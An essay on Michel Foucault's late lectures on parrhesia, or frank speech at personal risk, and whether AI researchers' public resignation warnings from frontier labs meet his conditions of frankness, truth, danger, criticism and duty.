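# Parrhesia and the public warnings of AI researchers

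## Foucault's last lectures and the dispute over AI warnings

Parrhesia is the ancient Greek word for frank speech in which a speaker tells a truth he believes, at some risk to himself, because he thinks he ought to. Greek writers used it from the late fifth century BC, at first mostly for the Athenian citizen's freedom to speak his mind and later for the frankness of an adviser who tells a king what the king does not want to hear. The French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) made it the main theme of his last lectures.

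Parrhesia is relevant to a current dispute. Since 2020, AI researchers have left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings about what these companies are building or how they are building it. Other researchers, some equally eminent, think the most serious warnings are exaggerated. Most people cannot check the technical claims and have to decide how much weight to give the fact that someone left a well-paid job before making them. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he meant to devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech", which could serve as a translation of parrhesia. Global News quotes the phrase in *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*.

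### From power and knowledge to the person who speaks

From 1970 until his death, Foucault held the chair of the History of Systems of Thought at the Collège de France in Paris, which awards no degrees and opens its lectures to everyone. Gutting and Oksala (2003), in *Michel Foucault*, describe him as a historian and philosopher with a wide following in the humanities and social sciences, and as an activist who helped found a group that gathered information about conditions in French prisons. His books of the 1960s dealt with madness, medicine and the human sciences. In the 1970s he turned to power. According to the Collège de France's short official biography, *Michel Foucault*, he turned in 1980 to how people question and shape their own conduct.

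Foucault's books of the 1970s seem an unlikely basis for a theory of brave truth-tellers. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), his history of the prison, he argued against the idea that knowledge stands outside power and can unmask it. As Ross (2008) reconstructs the argument in *Why is 'speaking the truth' fearless?*, the sciences that observe and classify human beings supply the techniques by which institutions make people productive and docile. Discipline regularly fails, and its failures create a demand for still more precise knowledge. In the first volume of his *History of Sexuality* (1976), Foucault applied the point to speech. He thought that people who talk openly about their sexual lives, even if they believe they are throwing off repression, give the state and the human sciences more material with which to manage them. In a lecture the same year, he said of truth that power "institutionalises,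 professionalises and rewards its pursuit".

In the lectures on parrhesia, the truth-teller could stay silent but speaks anyway and may suffer for it, and Foucault seems to admire him. Ross doubts that this fits easily with the earlier books, which had done much to question the ethical worth that courage and danger now give truth. Foucault partly answered this concern on 1 February 1984, when he told his audience that to read his work as a reduction of knowledge to power was "purely and simply a caricature". He said he was studying how ways of telling the truth, techniques of governing, and practices by which people form themselves affect one another, and that none of the three could be reduced to the others. Harcourt, in *Introducing The Courage of Truth*, counts the clarity of that statement among the main contributions of the last course. The statement explains where the late lectures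 belong in the larger project, but it leaves Ross's difficulty mostly unresolved. Foucault had called the emancipation of truth from power a chimera in the 1970s, and he still had to explain why a speaker's courage should make us trust him more.

In his late lectures, Foucault examined who is able to tell the truth, about what, with what consequences and in what relation to power. He told his Berkeley students that he was not dealing with "the problem of truth", and the lectures offer no test for whether a warning is correct.

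### The five sets of lectures

Foucault spoke at length about parrhesia on five occasions in a little over two years, and his account moved as he went.

- *The Hermeneutics of the Subject* was his course at the Collège de France in 1981–82. It concerns the ancient "care of the self", the exercises by which a person worked on his own character, and frank speech comes in as one technique among several.
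- "Parrēsia" was a single talk at the University of Grenoble on 18 May 1982. Foucault concentrated on the first two centuries of the Roman Empire, when frank speech was chiefly the business of a teacher or spiritual guide. As Michael Maidan reports in a review of the printed text, he described it as the opposite of flattery, a matter of choosing the right moment more than of following the rules of rhetoric, and a technique for use between people of unequal standing.
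- *The Government of Self and Others*, the course of 1982–83, took the subject into politics, with Euripides' *Ion*, the speeches of Pericles and Plato's letters as its main texts. In this course, according to Columbia Law School's *The Government of Self and Others*, Foucault first defined parrhesia through the speaker's acceptance of a risk, up to and including death.
- "Discourse and Truth" was a series of six lectures that he gave in English at the University of California, Berkeley, in October and November 1983. It has his most orderly definition, under five heads: frankness, truth, danger, criticism and duty.
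- *The Courage of Truth*, delivered in February and March 1984, was his last course. He died on 25 June. Its heroes are Socrates and the Cynics, philosophers who turned their whole way of living into a public challenge.

Harcourt finds two shifts in the final course. First, Foucault emphasizes courage rather than risk, and he expects it of the listener, who has to accept a hurtful truth, as well as the speaker. Second, he turns from the government of a city to the conduct of a life. Flynn, reviewing *Fearless Speech*, draws a similar contrast: parrhesia is above all a political virtue in the Berkeley lectures, but a moral one in the last Paris course, where it includes admitting the truth to oneself. Foucault therefore left no single doctrine to apply to the AI cases. By the Berkeley definition, a warning that exposed its author to no danger would not count as parrhesia. Someone working from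 the 1984 lectures would also ask how the company received the warning.

Foucault did not prepare any of the five for publication as a book. Listeners taped the Paris courses. The text of the 1983 course came out in French in January 2008, according to the Collège de France's *Government of self and others*, and the text of the last course came out a year later. The Grenoble talk appeared in a journal in 2012.

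The Berkeley lectures have the most awkward publication history, though English-speaking readers have relied on them heavily. They circulated from 2001 as *Fearless Speech*, a volume that Joseph Pearson compiled from tape recordings and that Foucault never revised or approved. Flynn took the words to be authentic and advised scholars to treat them as work in progress. Daniele Lorenzini, who prepared the French critical edition of 2016 with Henri-Paul Fruchaud, wrote in a comment under Progressive Geographies' *Michel Foucault, "Discourse and Truth" and "Parresia"* (2018) that the transcription was often incorrect and left out about 30% of what Foucault and his questioners said. Lorenzini was defending his own edition, but Maidan, who had no part in it, also found that *Fearless Speech* dropped the exchanges with the audience and reads more like a summary than a transcript. The full English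 text is Foucault (2019), *"Discourse and Truth" and "Parrēsia"*, which includes the Grenoble talk.

The 2001 volume seems to have done little damage to the definition of parrhesia itself. In Maidan's summary of the new edition, the speaker has the same relations to truth, danger, criticism and moral law as in the old one. Readers of the 2001 volume mainly missed Foucault thinking aloud in response to questions.

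### The word and its first uses

*Parrhesia* combines *pan*, "everything", with *rhema*, "that which is said", and the verb *parrhesiazesthai* literally means "to say everything". In *Discourse and Truth*, Foucault began with this etymology and gave the usual translations, "free speech" in English and *franc-parler* in French. The noun for a person who speaks this way, *parrhesiastes* (in English, parrhesiast), came late. Foucault found it only in Greek authors of the Roman period, such as Plutarch and Lucian, and not in any classical text. John Chrysostom was still using *parrhesia* around AD 400.

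The literal meaning of parrhesia, "saying everything", can mislead. It can mean saying whatever comes into one's head, and Plato used the word this way when he described bad democracies, where anyone may tell his fellow citizens anything, however stupid or dangerous. This is bad parrhesia, unrestrained or crowd-pleasing talk that passes for frankness. The literal meaning might also suggest that a frank speaker must hold nothing back. Foucault said at Berkeley that the parrhesiast hides nothing of what he thinks, but in Grenoble the year before he had told his host Joly, a specialist in Greek philosophy, that "telling all" did not seem to him fundamental to the notion. The difference matters to anyone with trade secrets to keep. A researcher who explains why he left a company but stays silent about its unreleased models has not said everything, but that alone would be an odd reason to deny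 that he spoke frankly.

The earliest known uses of the word parrhesia are in the tragedies of Euripides, and Foucault discussed six of the plays. In *Hippolytus* (428 BC) Phaedra, who has fallen in love with her stepson, vows never to dishonour her family, because she wants her sons to live in Athens and speak their minds there like free men. She says that a man who knows of a parent's disgrace becomes a slave. In *The Phoenician Women* (about 411–409 BC) Jocasta asks her son Polyneices what is hardest about exile, and he answers that an exile has no right of free speech and must put up with the stupidity of those who rule. Foucault concluded from the exchange that nothing limits a ruler's folly where nobody may criticise him. In both plays parrhesia depends on a man's standing as a citizen, and he can lose it through banishment or family shame.

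In other plays by Euripides, an inferior has to ask for parrhesia. A herdsman in *The Bacchae* (about 407–406 BC) brings King Pentheus bad news and first asks whether he may speak freely or should hold back. In *Electra* (415 BC), Electra asks her mother, the queen, much the same thing. Both are promised safety before they speak, and from these scenes Foucault drew the idea of a parrhesiastic pact, in which the more powerful listener agrees to hear an unwelcome truth without punishing the speaker. Parrhesia has a larger part in two further plays. Foucault read *Ion* (about 418–417 BC) as being about parrhesia throughout, since Apollo keeps silent at his own oracle and human beings have to bring out the truth themselves. By the time of *Orestes*, ten years later, the word had acquired its bad sense as well as its good one.

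An employee of an AI company is in something like both positions. He is like the herdsman when he addresses the chief executive, because he depends on the executive's temper. When he writes to the public, he speaks as one citizen to others, though his employer may still be able to punish him for it.

### Resignations, contracts and shares

A frontier laboratory is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Public departures from these companies date back to at least December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found the present generation of AI, left Google in May 2023 and began speaking publicly about AI's dangers. NDTV's *Is AI A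 Danger To Humanity?* lists several departures from OpenAI in 2024 and ends its chronology with Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Google engineer Robert O'Callahan left later that month, according to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*, and news outlets were still covering the warnings in November. The grounds for the warnings vary widely. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week Sharma left Anthropic, objected to advertisements in ChatGPT. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observed that key staff still at Anthropic had publicly endorsed Coxon's view.

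Newspapers tend to call all these people whistleblowers. In the stricter sense, a whistleblower is a present or former member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing there to someone able to act on it. A researcher who says the whole industry is moving too fast may not have disclosed any particular wrongdoing, and may not have addressed anyone able to act on the warning.

What a departing researcher stands to lose depends largely on two features of employment at these companies. One is the non-disparagement agreement, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the former employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign exit terms that would have kept him from voicing his concerns. The other is equity, which is pay in the form of company shares or rights to shares that employees earn in stages by staying on. Equity already earned is called vested. Employees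 who leave normally lose the unvested part; Coxon left two months before his was due to vest. When a company makes signing a non-disparagement agreement a condition of keeping vested equity, employees who refuse lose pay they thought was already theirs.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is among the researchers who reject the gravest warnings. He considers the fear of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and regards centralised control of AI as the greater danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Other sceptics fear that talk of doomsday will bring in rules that favour the largest companies over their smaller competitors. Foucault would have recognised this argument when he wrote *Discipline and Punish*, because it concerns whose power a warning increases rather than whether the speaker is sincere. By the time of his Berkeley lectures, he would have asked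 what the speaker risked by giving the warning. A researcher could take a serious risk by giving a warning that also helps powerful companies. Both questions also apply to LeCun's reassurances.

Foucault gave some reason to doubt that the warnings fit the model of parrhesia when he remarked at Berkeley that parrhesia in its Greek sense can apparently no longer occur under modern ideas of evidence. The warnings also draw on more than one kind of authority. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that superintelligent AI built with present methods would end in catastrophe, told TVW that the median view in a survey of AI researchers was "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone. He was appealing to certified expertise, the credibility that comes from credentials, office, method and the judgement of qualified peers. Coxon could claim some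 of that as well, but his warning made news because he had given up his job and his shares, and it is not obvious what a listener may conclude from that about the danger itself.

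## What makes speech parrhesia

At Berkeley, Foucault explained the five conditions in his definition mostly through people who come close to practising parrhesia, such as a grammar teacher, a king and a criminal under interrogation. Some of them fail two conditions, so finding a speaker who fails only one takes a little invention.

### The five conditions

Frankness concerns the relation between a speaker and what he says. The parrhesiast says fully and exactly what he has in mind, in the most direct words he can find, and makes clear that the opinion is his own. Foucault gave the form of such a statement as "I am the one who thinks this and that". Rhetoric makes it harder for the hearer to see what the speaker thinks, because its techniques for winning over an audience work whether or not he believes his own case. A courtier might think the king's taxes unjust and feel bound to say so,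 but tell the king that "people are saying" they are unjust. He would fail only in frankness, because he would be telling a dangerous truth while hiding that the opinion is his own.

Blunt words are an unreliable sign of frankness. Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric, discussed free speech alongside the figures that stir an audience's emotions, but described it as a natural exclamation without artifice. Foucault called it the zero degree of those figures. But once a rhetoric handbook includes artless speech, a student can practise it.

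The truth condition excludes bad parrhesia, the frank talk of a chatterer who may anger powerful people but does not ask whether what he says is true. Christian writers used *parrhesia* in this bad sense more often than Plato had. They contrasted it with silence and thought that a mind which voices its every movement cannot contemplate God. Foucault held that the good parrhesiast says what he knows to be true, so that what he believes and what is really true always coincide. This requires much more than sincerity, and it causes most of the trouble when people apply the concept to modern cases.

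Readers of Foucault tend to remember his condition that the speaker must be in danger. A Greek grammar teacher tells children the truth and has no doubts about it, but he is not a parrhesiast, because he risks nothing by teaching. A king or tyrant generally cannot use parrhesia for the same reason. The risk does not have to be death. A politician uses parrhesia when he defends an unpopular opinion and may lose his following, and so does someone who tells a friend that he is doing wrong and may lose the friend. The grammar teacher and the king also fail other conditions, since the teacher criticises nobody and the king speaks from above. A man who tells a friend he is in the wrong, knowing that this friend always takes criticism well, fails only because he is in no danger. Foucault's reason for requiring danger concerned the speaker's relation to himself. Someone who speaks when he could live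 in safety by keeping quiet prefers being a truth-teller to staying alive and being false to himself.

Foucault's criticism condition requires the speaker's danger to come from the power of the truth to hurt or anger the person who hears it. He thought that a defendant who sincerely says something true at his trial may therefore not be using parrhesia, even if the court can use the statement against him. A speaker using parrhesia criticizes how the hearer acts or thinks, or admits a wrong of his own to someone who can punish him for it, rather than trying to demonstrate a truth. Foucault added that the speaker is always weaker than the hearer. A pupil can use parrhesia towards his teacher and a citizen towards the majority, but a father who scolds his child is not using it.

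This last claim is hard to reconcile with Foucault's example of the friend, since friends are roughly equals. *The architectonic of Foucault's critique* (Lorenzini and Tiisala, 2023) suggests a way to reconcile them by describing the hearer as someone who can exert power over the speaker, if only by ending their relationship. On that view, a friend has power over a speaker who would mind losing the friendship.

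A public warning may also fail to meet the condition. A researcher who tells newspaper readers that his company is reckless gives them little reason to be angry, and any punishment will come from the company. If the readers are his only audience, he is in a similar position to the defendant. He meets the condition if he also addresses the company through the newspaper, as writers of open letters usually do.

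The last condition is duty. The speaker must be free to keep silent, and he must speak because he thinks he ought to. A man who tells the truth under torture does not use parrhesia, and neither does a criminal whose judges force him to confess. Foucault did count it as parrhesia if the criminal confesses voluntarily, out of a sense of moral obligation. An employee who criticises his company only because a court has ordered him to testify would also fail this condition, at least until he volunteers something nobody asked him. Foucault also contrasted moral duty with self-interest. A courtier who denounces the king's cruelty because a rival prince is paying him can be accurate, frank and in great danger without being a parrhesiast. Few people who criticise an employer have only one motive, and Foucault did not say how pure the motive has to be.

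### Plato before Dionysius

Earlier in 1983, in his Paris lecture of 12 January, Foucault had approached the subject through a single scene from Plutarch's life of Dion. Lorenzini quotes the passage at length in *Performative, Passionate, and Parrhesiastic Utterance*. Dion was Plato's disciple and the brother-in-law of Dionysius, the tyrant of Syracuse in Sicily. While Plato was Dion's guest, he and the tyrant talked about virtue, especially courage. Plato argued that tyrants are anything but courageous, and then that just men live happily and unjust men do not. Dionysius thought the remarks were about him, and the other listeners' delight annoyed him further. He asked Plato why he had come to Sicily. Plato said he was looking for a good man, and Dionysius replied that he had clearly not found one yet. Dion put Plato on a ship back to Greece with a Spartan named Pollis. Dionysius secretly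 asked Pollis to kill Plato on the voyage or, failing that, to sell him into slavery.

Foucault called the scene exemplary. He also pointed out that Plato says in his dialogues that the just are happy and the unjust unhappy, but was not using parrhesia each time he said it. When Plato expressed the same opinion to Dionysius, it was parrhesia, so a statement's content cannot define parrhesia. The published lecture, *12 January 1983* (Foucault, 2010), also distinguishes parrhesia from demonstration, teaching and discussion. Plato was arguing and teaching at the tyrant's court, as he could have done in Athens, but in Syracuse he did not know what might happen to him as a result. Foucault, as quoted by Lorenzini, called this "an unspecified price", which could include the speaker's life.

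In Plutarch's account, Plato spoke about tyrants in general and left Dionysius to see the application. He was less direct than Foucault's summary of the scene suggests, in which a man stands up to a tyrant and tells him the truth. Plato also falls a little short of the Berkeley standard of frankness, which is to use the most direct words available. Lorenzini allows for such cases by requiring that the speaker intentionally direct his words at someone who has reason to feel that they question the way he lives. A general statement can meet that requirement if everyone in the room knows whom it fits.

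### Why parrhesia is not a performative

In the second hour of the lecture, Foucault compared parrhesia with the performative utterance, a notion he took from the English philosopher J. L. Austin. A performative does the thing it mentions, provided that the right person says it in the right circumstances. For example, a chairman opens a meeting by saying "The meeting is open". Foucault thought the performative was the exact opposite of parrhesia, because parrhesia opens an unspecified risk, publicly expresses a personal conviction, and takes courage freely exercised.

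The risk is unspecified because the outcome isn't fixed in advance. Everyone knows beforehand that the chairman's words will open the meeting, but nobody could have known what Plato's remarks would lead to. Dionysius might have laughed them off, or even reformed. As Lorenzini quotes the lecture, introducing the truth makes unknown effects possible even in a familiar, almost institutional setting, such as an adviser's audience with a king.

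A parrhesiast declares that he really holds what he is saying to be true, whereas a chairman can open a meeting whatever his convictions, even if he is bored or dozes off during it. Lorenzini and Tiisala quote Foucault's description of a double commitment, in which the speaker binds himself both to the statement and to being the person who made it, with all the consequences.

Finally, the chairman can open the meeting because of his office, whereas the parrhesiast relies on his own freedom. But status mattered a great deal in Athens. At Berkeley, Foucault said that a speaker usually had to be a male citizen who knew his own ancestry, and *Fearless Speech* records his remark to a student that women, foreigners, slaves and children generally had no parrhesia. A citizen's status allowed him to speak in the assembly, but it did not determine what he said there or what the assembly did to him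 afterwards.

A resignation letter can contain both kinds of utterance. The sentence in which an employee resigns is a performative, and it ends his employment on known terms whatever he feels as he writes it. If he also accuses the management of recklessness, no rule determines what will follow. A non-disparagement agreement makes the distinction less clear, because it can attach a known penalty to criticism. On a strict reading of "unspecified", that penalty would not count towards the risk that parrhesia requires. It seems more sensible to count it, since the employee still cannot know what else will happen to him, and since it would be strange if a company could make its critics' speech less courageous by writing the penalty down.

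Ribard (2008), in *Foucault*, takes the contrast between parrhesia and the performative as a sign that Foucault was deliberately staying outside the philosophy of language. He wanted to study how the act of saying something can change the person who says it, and he called this approach "dramatics", as distinct from pragmatics, the study of how language works in its setting. Ribard notes that a reader might complain that Foucault cuts speech off from its social conditions, or that the characters he proposes to study, such as the prophet and the scholar, all have a recognised status and so could be left to pragmatics after all. She advises against pressing either complaint too quickly, because she thinks Foucault wanted to write a history of thought as a form of action. The complaint about social conditions is harder to set aside when the speakers are employees, whose savings and job prospects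 strongly affect which of them can risk speaking.

### The least a speaker can risk

In his last course, Foucault turned from risk to courage and also named the smallest risk that parrhesia requires. Harcourt quotes him as saying that the minimal form of courage is to risk "breaking and ending the relationship to the other person", the relationship that made it possible to speak.

The example of the friend at Berkeley had already suggested this. Lorenzini tests the idea on a harder case, the Roman philosopher Seneca's letters to his friend Lucilius, which Foucault had discussed at Grenoble. Seneca wanted his letters to be as unstudied as talk between two people on a walk, and to convince Lucilius that he not only thought what he wrote but loved it. Lucilius had asked for this guidance and could not harm his teacher, so it is not obvious that Seneca was risking anything. Lorenzini answers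 that questioning how a friend lives may damage the friendship beyond repair, even if the friend was willing to listen. Lorenzini and Tiisala describe a scale of risks that rises from the loss of a friendship through threats, dismissal and prison to injury and death.

Because the limit is so low, parrhesia is fairly ordinary and can happen in any marriage or office. But a merely tactless remark does not qualify, because the speaker has to know what he is risking. This is why Lorenzini lists danger and courage as separate conditions. A new employee who criticises the chief executive's favourite project without realising whose it is puts himself in danger without showing courage.

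The minimum risk also depends on a relationship that existed before the speech. An employee has one with his employer, but a stranger who denounces the company online does not, so his denunciation counts as parrhesia only if he risks something else. An employee who has already given notice for other reasons is an awkward case, because the relationship is ending whatever he says.

### Whether the speaker has to be right

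Foucault told his Berkeley audience that he had never found an ancient Greek text in which a parrhesiast seems to doubt that he has the truth. He contrasted this with Descartes, who was not certain that a belief was true until he had clear and distinct evidence for it. For the Greeks, as Foucault read them, having certain moral qualities was the evidence that a man had access to the truth, and courage was the sign of his sincerity. How to recognise a truth-teller was an important question in antiquity, and Plutarch and the physician Galen both discussed it. But Foucault believed that the question of how a truth-teller can be certain he is right was modern and foreign to the Greeks.

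This may well be a correct report of what the texts take for granted, although Socrates, one of Foucault's main examples of a parrhesiast, stressed his own ignorance. But it does not give anyone a usable test. Two advisers may risk their lives equally by telling the same king opposite things about whether he will win a war, and at most one of them can be right. If good character gave access to the truth, and courage were enough to show good character, both advisers would be right.

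Ross explains why Foucault's Berkeley lectures link danger and truth so closely. On her reading, the parrhesiast tells truths that other people could also see but choose not to, so all that is missing is someone brave enough to say them. She compares this with Kant, who blamed people's intellectual immaturity on laziness and cowardice rather than a lack of intelligence. In the human sciences, as Foucault had described them in the 1970s, truth is instead hidden and has to be discovered. If the truth is in plain view and people lack the will to say it, courage is the right quality to look for in a speaker.

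On this account, danger marks the speaker as an example of someone who has chosen a life of truth over a safe one. It also gives truth the ethical value that Ross finds hard to reconcile with Foucault's earlier work on power. She also observes that Foucault's examples come from the wrong kind of society. A philosopher who confronts a tyrant faces sovereign power, but Foucault had argued that disciplinary power had overlaid sovereign power in the modern period.

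Lorenzini and Tiisala offer a way to reconcile the two by distinguishing parrhesia from avowal, in which a person tells the truth about himself and by doing so comes under someone else's authority. A man who says "I am mad" becomes subject to psychiatrists, who may cure him but will also manage him. Foucault criticised avowal because it helps those in power control people, and valued parrhesia because it lets people resist. This distinction seems right for the clear cases. The voluntary confession that Foucault accepted at Berkeley is less clear, because a criminal who confesses to someone with power over him has put himself under that person's authority, much as the patient has.

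Even if Foucault was consistent, Ross's description of parrhesia suggests that it fits some disclosures better than others. If a company has skipped a safety test that it promised to run, any insider can tell the truth about it. But nobody knows whether AI systems will escape human control within ten years, and people can disagree about it without being lazy or cowardly.

Lorenzini changes what "truth" means in the truth condition. He begins with the British philosopher A. J. Ayer, who held that moral judgements such as "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" express feelings and are neither true nor false. Lorenzini accepts this for Plato's remarks about tyrants. In his view, such remarks matter for their truthfulness, which means that the speaker believes them, ties himself to them by accepting a risk, and lives by them. At Grenoble, Foucault had put the last point in the first person,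 saying that he tells a truth only inasmuch as it is "what I am myself".

Lorenzini's full list has seven conditions: no fixed effect, the speaker's freedom, criticism, danger, courage, transparency and "alethurgy", Foucault's term for the act by which truth is made manifest. He departs from the Berkeley five by making the contrast with the performative a separate condition and by dropping duty, keeping only the freedom that Foucault had paired with it. Lorenzini acknowledges that he is going beyond Foucault, who was describing a historical practice whose meaning changed over time and was not trying to give a single definition.

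Lorenzini adds John Henry Newman's distinction between notional and real assent. People give notional assent to "2 and 2 make 4", which commits them to nothing. Real assent involves the whole person, and someone who gives it understands that it will change his life. According to Lorenzini, a parrhesiast has already given real assent to what he says, and he makes it impossible for his hearer to respond with notional assent alone. The distinction is useful for AI risk, where a person can put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and carry on as before. He may have good reasons for this, but it is fair to ask which kind of assent he has given.

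On Lorenzini's account, the facts can't refute a parrhesiast, but this holds only for his moral statements, and it relies on Ayer's view of moral judgement, which many philosophers reject. "You ought not to build this" may be neither true nor false, but a prediction that AI will kill most people by 2030 is a claim about the world, and it will turn out true or false whatever its author gave up to make it. Lorenzini's later distinction between truth and its force is more helpful with such claims. Lorenzini (2023) argues in *The Force of Truth* that Foucault never questioned truth itself, but studied the force by which some truth claims come to govern people's conduct while others do not. A speaker's sacrifice can add a great deal to the force of a prediction without making it any more likely to come true.

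### Brave, sincere and mistaken

Suppose an adviser tells a king that the king's favourite general is planning a coup. The adviser has good evidence and believes the accusation, but the general turns out to be innocent. The adviser could have stayed silent, but he spoke because he thought it his duty, knowing that the king might have him executed.

By Foucault's wording at Berkeley, the adviser did not use parrhesia, because he did not know what he thought he knew. This verdict has some merit, since fanatics are often brave and sincere, and it is odd to call a man a truth-teller for spreading a falsehood. But the king could not have applied the test when he needed it, because he would have had to find out whether the general was guilty before he could tell whether the adviser was a parrhesiast. By then the question would hardly have mattered. Applying the test to a forecast about the next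 ten years would mean waiting until they had passed.

Lorenzini and Tiisala use a weaker standard, taken from the scholars Ineke Sluiter and Ralph Rosen. The parrhesiast must believe that what he says is true, or at least true to the best of his knowledge. The adviser meets this standard. Lorenzini and Tiisala insist that sincerity is not enough. Someone who tells his partner "I feel tired today" is usually sincere, but he is not using parrhesia, because he runs no risk.

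The phrase "to the best of his knowledge" has to require more than belief, or the chatterer will qualify, since he too may believe whatever he is saying at the moment. Suppose an engineer hears a rumour that his company has covered up a serious accident. He publishes it at the risk of his job, without first asking the colleague at the next desk, who was there. He is brave and believes what he says, but he neglected to check the rumour when he could easily have done so, and this brings him closer to bad parrhesia than to the good kind.

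The AI cases call for the weaker standard, together with this requirement of care. A speaker counts as a parrhesiast if he plainly states, as his own opinion, something he believes to be true after taking reasonable trouble to check it. He must be criticising someone who can retaliate, and he must know that he is risking at least his relationship with that person. He must also be free to keep silent, and speak because he thinks he ought to. This standard drops the guarantee of truth that Foucault found in the Greek texts, so calling a researcher a parrhesiast does not imply that his warning is correct. A researcher who tells his alarmed superiors that their fears are groundless can meet the same conditions, whether or not he is right.

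## The hearer's part, and frank speech in a democracy

In the parrhesiastic pact that Foucault found in *The Bacchae* and *Electra*, a listener who has the power to punish the speaker promises not to. The pact requires a good deal of the listener and protects the speaker less than it seems to.

### Promises of safety

The herdsman in *The Bacchae* has to tell King Pentheus that the women of Thebes have left the city and are doing strange and terrible things in the countryside. Messengers were traditionally rewarded for good news and risked punishment for bad news, so he admits that he is afraid of the king's temper. Pentheus promises not to punish him, since anger should not fall on the innocent, and says that the worse the report is, the more heavily he will punish the man who led the women astray. As Foucault described the exchange, the king has power but lacks the truth, which his powerless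 servant has.

The king has to control himself as well as make the promise. If he loses his temper, he will not hear the truth and will govern badly. Foucault called the contract a moral obligation without any institutional foundation, and pointed out that the herdsman is still vulnerable as the king's servant. The promise limits the herdsman's risk, but he still needs some courage to speak.

Pentheus keeps his word, which is easy because the news makes him angry with someone else. The herdsman questions the king's policy only at the end of his report, when he advises him to welcome the new god, Dionysus, into the city. Pentheus ignores this advice and calls out his troops.

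The promise also fails in *Electra*. Queen Clytemnestra, who has murdered her husband Agamemnon, tells her daughter Electra why she did it and invites her to speak freely and prove that he did not deserve to die. Electra asks whether her mother will take revenge after listening. Clytemnestra assures her that she will not, and Electra accuses her to her face. The queen does not know that her son Orestes has just killed her lover Aegisthus and is hiding nearby. A few minutes later, her children kill her too. Foucault remarked that Electra, not the queen, subverts the contract, which becomes a trap for the person who granted it.

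Foucault's formula for the pact requires only that the speaker tell the truth, so it gives the listener no protection. A manager who invites frank criticism in a private meeting and reads it in a newspaper the next day might feel that the employee had broken an understanding, but the pact doesn't require the employee to keep the criticism private.

Under the Greek kings who followed Alexander, frank speech became the duty of royal advisers, who also spoke on behalf of people who were absent. Most Greek historians judged a king partly by how he treated these advisers, and they considered a king who ignored or punished honest advice a tyrant. The prospect of this judgment gave kings a reason to keep their promises, but it did not help advisers they had already executed.

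### Isegoria and parrhesia

An assembly cannot make a promise as Pentheus can. It has thousands of members, nobody can answer for all of them, and the citizens who vote next month may not be those who voted today. Foucault told his Berkeley audience that the Athenians sometimes exiled leaders just for proposing something the majority opposed, or because a leader's influence seemed to limit the assembly's freedom. Any citizen may address an assembly, so it also has to decide which of many speakers to believe.

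The Greek word for this equal right to speak is *isegoria*. A herald opened the debate by asking who wished to speak, and any citizen could come forward. Critical Legal Thinking's *Parrēsia* (2014), a summary of the last two Paris courses, distinguishes this right, which everyone has, from parrhesia, a practice of the few, who compete for the leadership of the city by telling it the truth. A citizen who attended every meeting but never spoke would have had isegoria without using parrhesia.

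Foucault did not always separate parrhesia from isegoria so sharply. At Berkeley he at one point called parrhesia a civic right that the Athenian constitution guaranteed, and at another point said that, unlike isegoria, it had no clear institutional definition. He probably meant that the law could let everyone speak but could not determine who was able to tell the truth.

*Ion* is about a young man who wants more than the legal right. Ion is a servant in Apollo's temple at Delphi and does not know who his parents are. Xuthus, the foreign-born king of Athens, wrongly believes that Ion is his son and offers to take him home as his heir. Ion is reluctant because he expects citizens without power to hate him, capable men who keep out of politics to laugh at him, and politicians to try to get rid of a new rival. He hopes that his unknown mother is Athenian, because a foreigner may become a citizen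 in name while "his mouth remains a slave". Beaulieu (2010), reviewing the French edition of the courses, stresses that citizenship and inherited power were not enough for parrhesia, since a man could have both and still be unable to govern well.

Ion's mother turns out to be Creusa, the queen of Athens, whom Apollo raped when she was a girl. As a woman, she has no right to address the assembly, but she stands before the closed doors of the god's temple and publicly accuses him of raping her and abandoning their child. Nobody has promised her safety, and Apollo never appears. Foucault counted her accusation as parrhesia because she depends on the god she is accusing and he could retaliate. Her frankness also helps reveal the truth about Ion's birth, which gives him the right to speak in Athens.

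### The four elements of political parrhesia

Foucault (2010), in *2 February 1983*, describes a "constitutive rectangle" of parrhesia, with a different condition at each corner. He explains them as follows in *El gobierno de si y de los otros*, the Spanish edition of the same course.

- Democracy is the formal condition. All citizens are equal and free to speak, and so to take part in decisions.
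- Ascendancy is the de facto condition. Some speakers get others to listen, persuade them and lead them.
- Truth is a condition on what these leading speakers say, which has to be rational and true.
- Courage is the moral condition. Speakers in a democracy have rivals, and anyone who wants to tell the truth must be willing to face them.

Beaulieu paraphrases the truth condition as an ability to distinguish truth from falsehood. In Foucault's lecture, the speech itself must be true. The difference matters because a speaker may tell an assembly the truth even if no one there can recognise it. Later in the course Foucault listed four features of early Greek parrhesia, which Columbia Law School gives as its tie to democracy, its dependence on institutions, its elite character, and its connection with danger and envy. That list describes the practice he had found in the texts, while the rectangle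 sets out what parrhesia needs to work well.

Foucault's model of parrhesia working well was Pericles, the leading Athenian statesman at the start of the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC). Thucydides, the historian of the war, gives Pericles three major speeches. Foucault acknowledged that the word *parrhesia* does not occur in them, and he set aside the question of how far they are Pericles' own.

Before the first speech, Spartan envoys have delivered something close to an ultimatum. Many citizens speak in the assembly, and they disagree about whether to go to war. Then Pericles, the most influential man in Athens, says that his advice is the same as ever, not to give in. He asks those he persuades to stand by their common decision if things go badly, or else to claim no credit if things go well. Foucault found all four corners of the rectangle in this scene: an open debate, a speaker with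 ascendancy, an opinion that Pericles identifies as his own, and the risk that the city will turn on him if the war goes wrong.

He also called Pericles' request a parrhesiastic pact, but it differs from the one in *The Bacchae*. Pentheus promises not to punish a man for reporting what has already happened, while Pericles is giving advice about the future and wants his listeners to share responsibility for the result. Anyone who predicts what AI will do is closer to Pericles, because listeners may give up a great deal to act on the prediction and find out years later that it was wrong.

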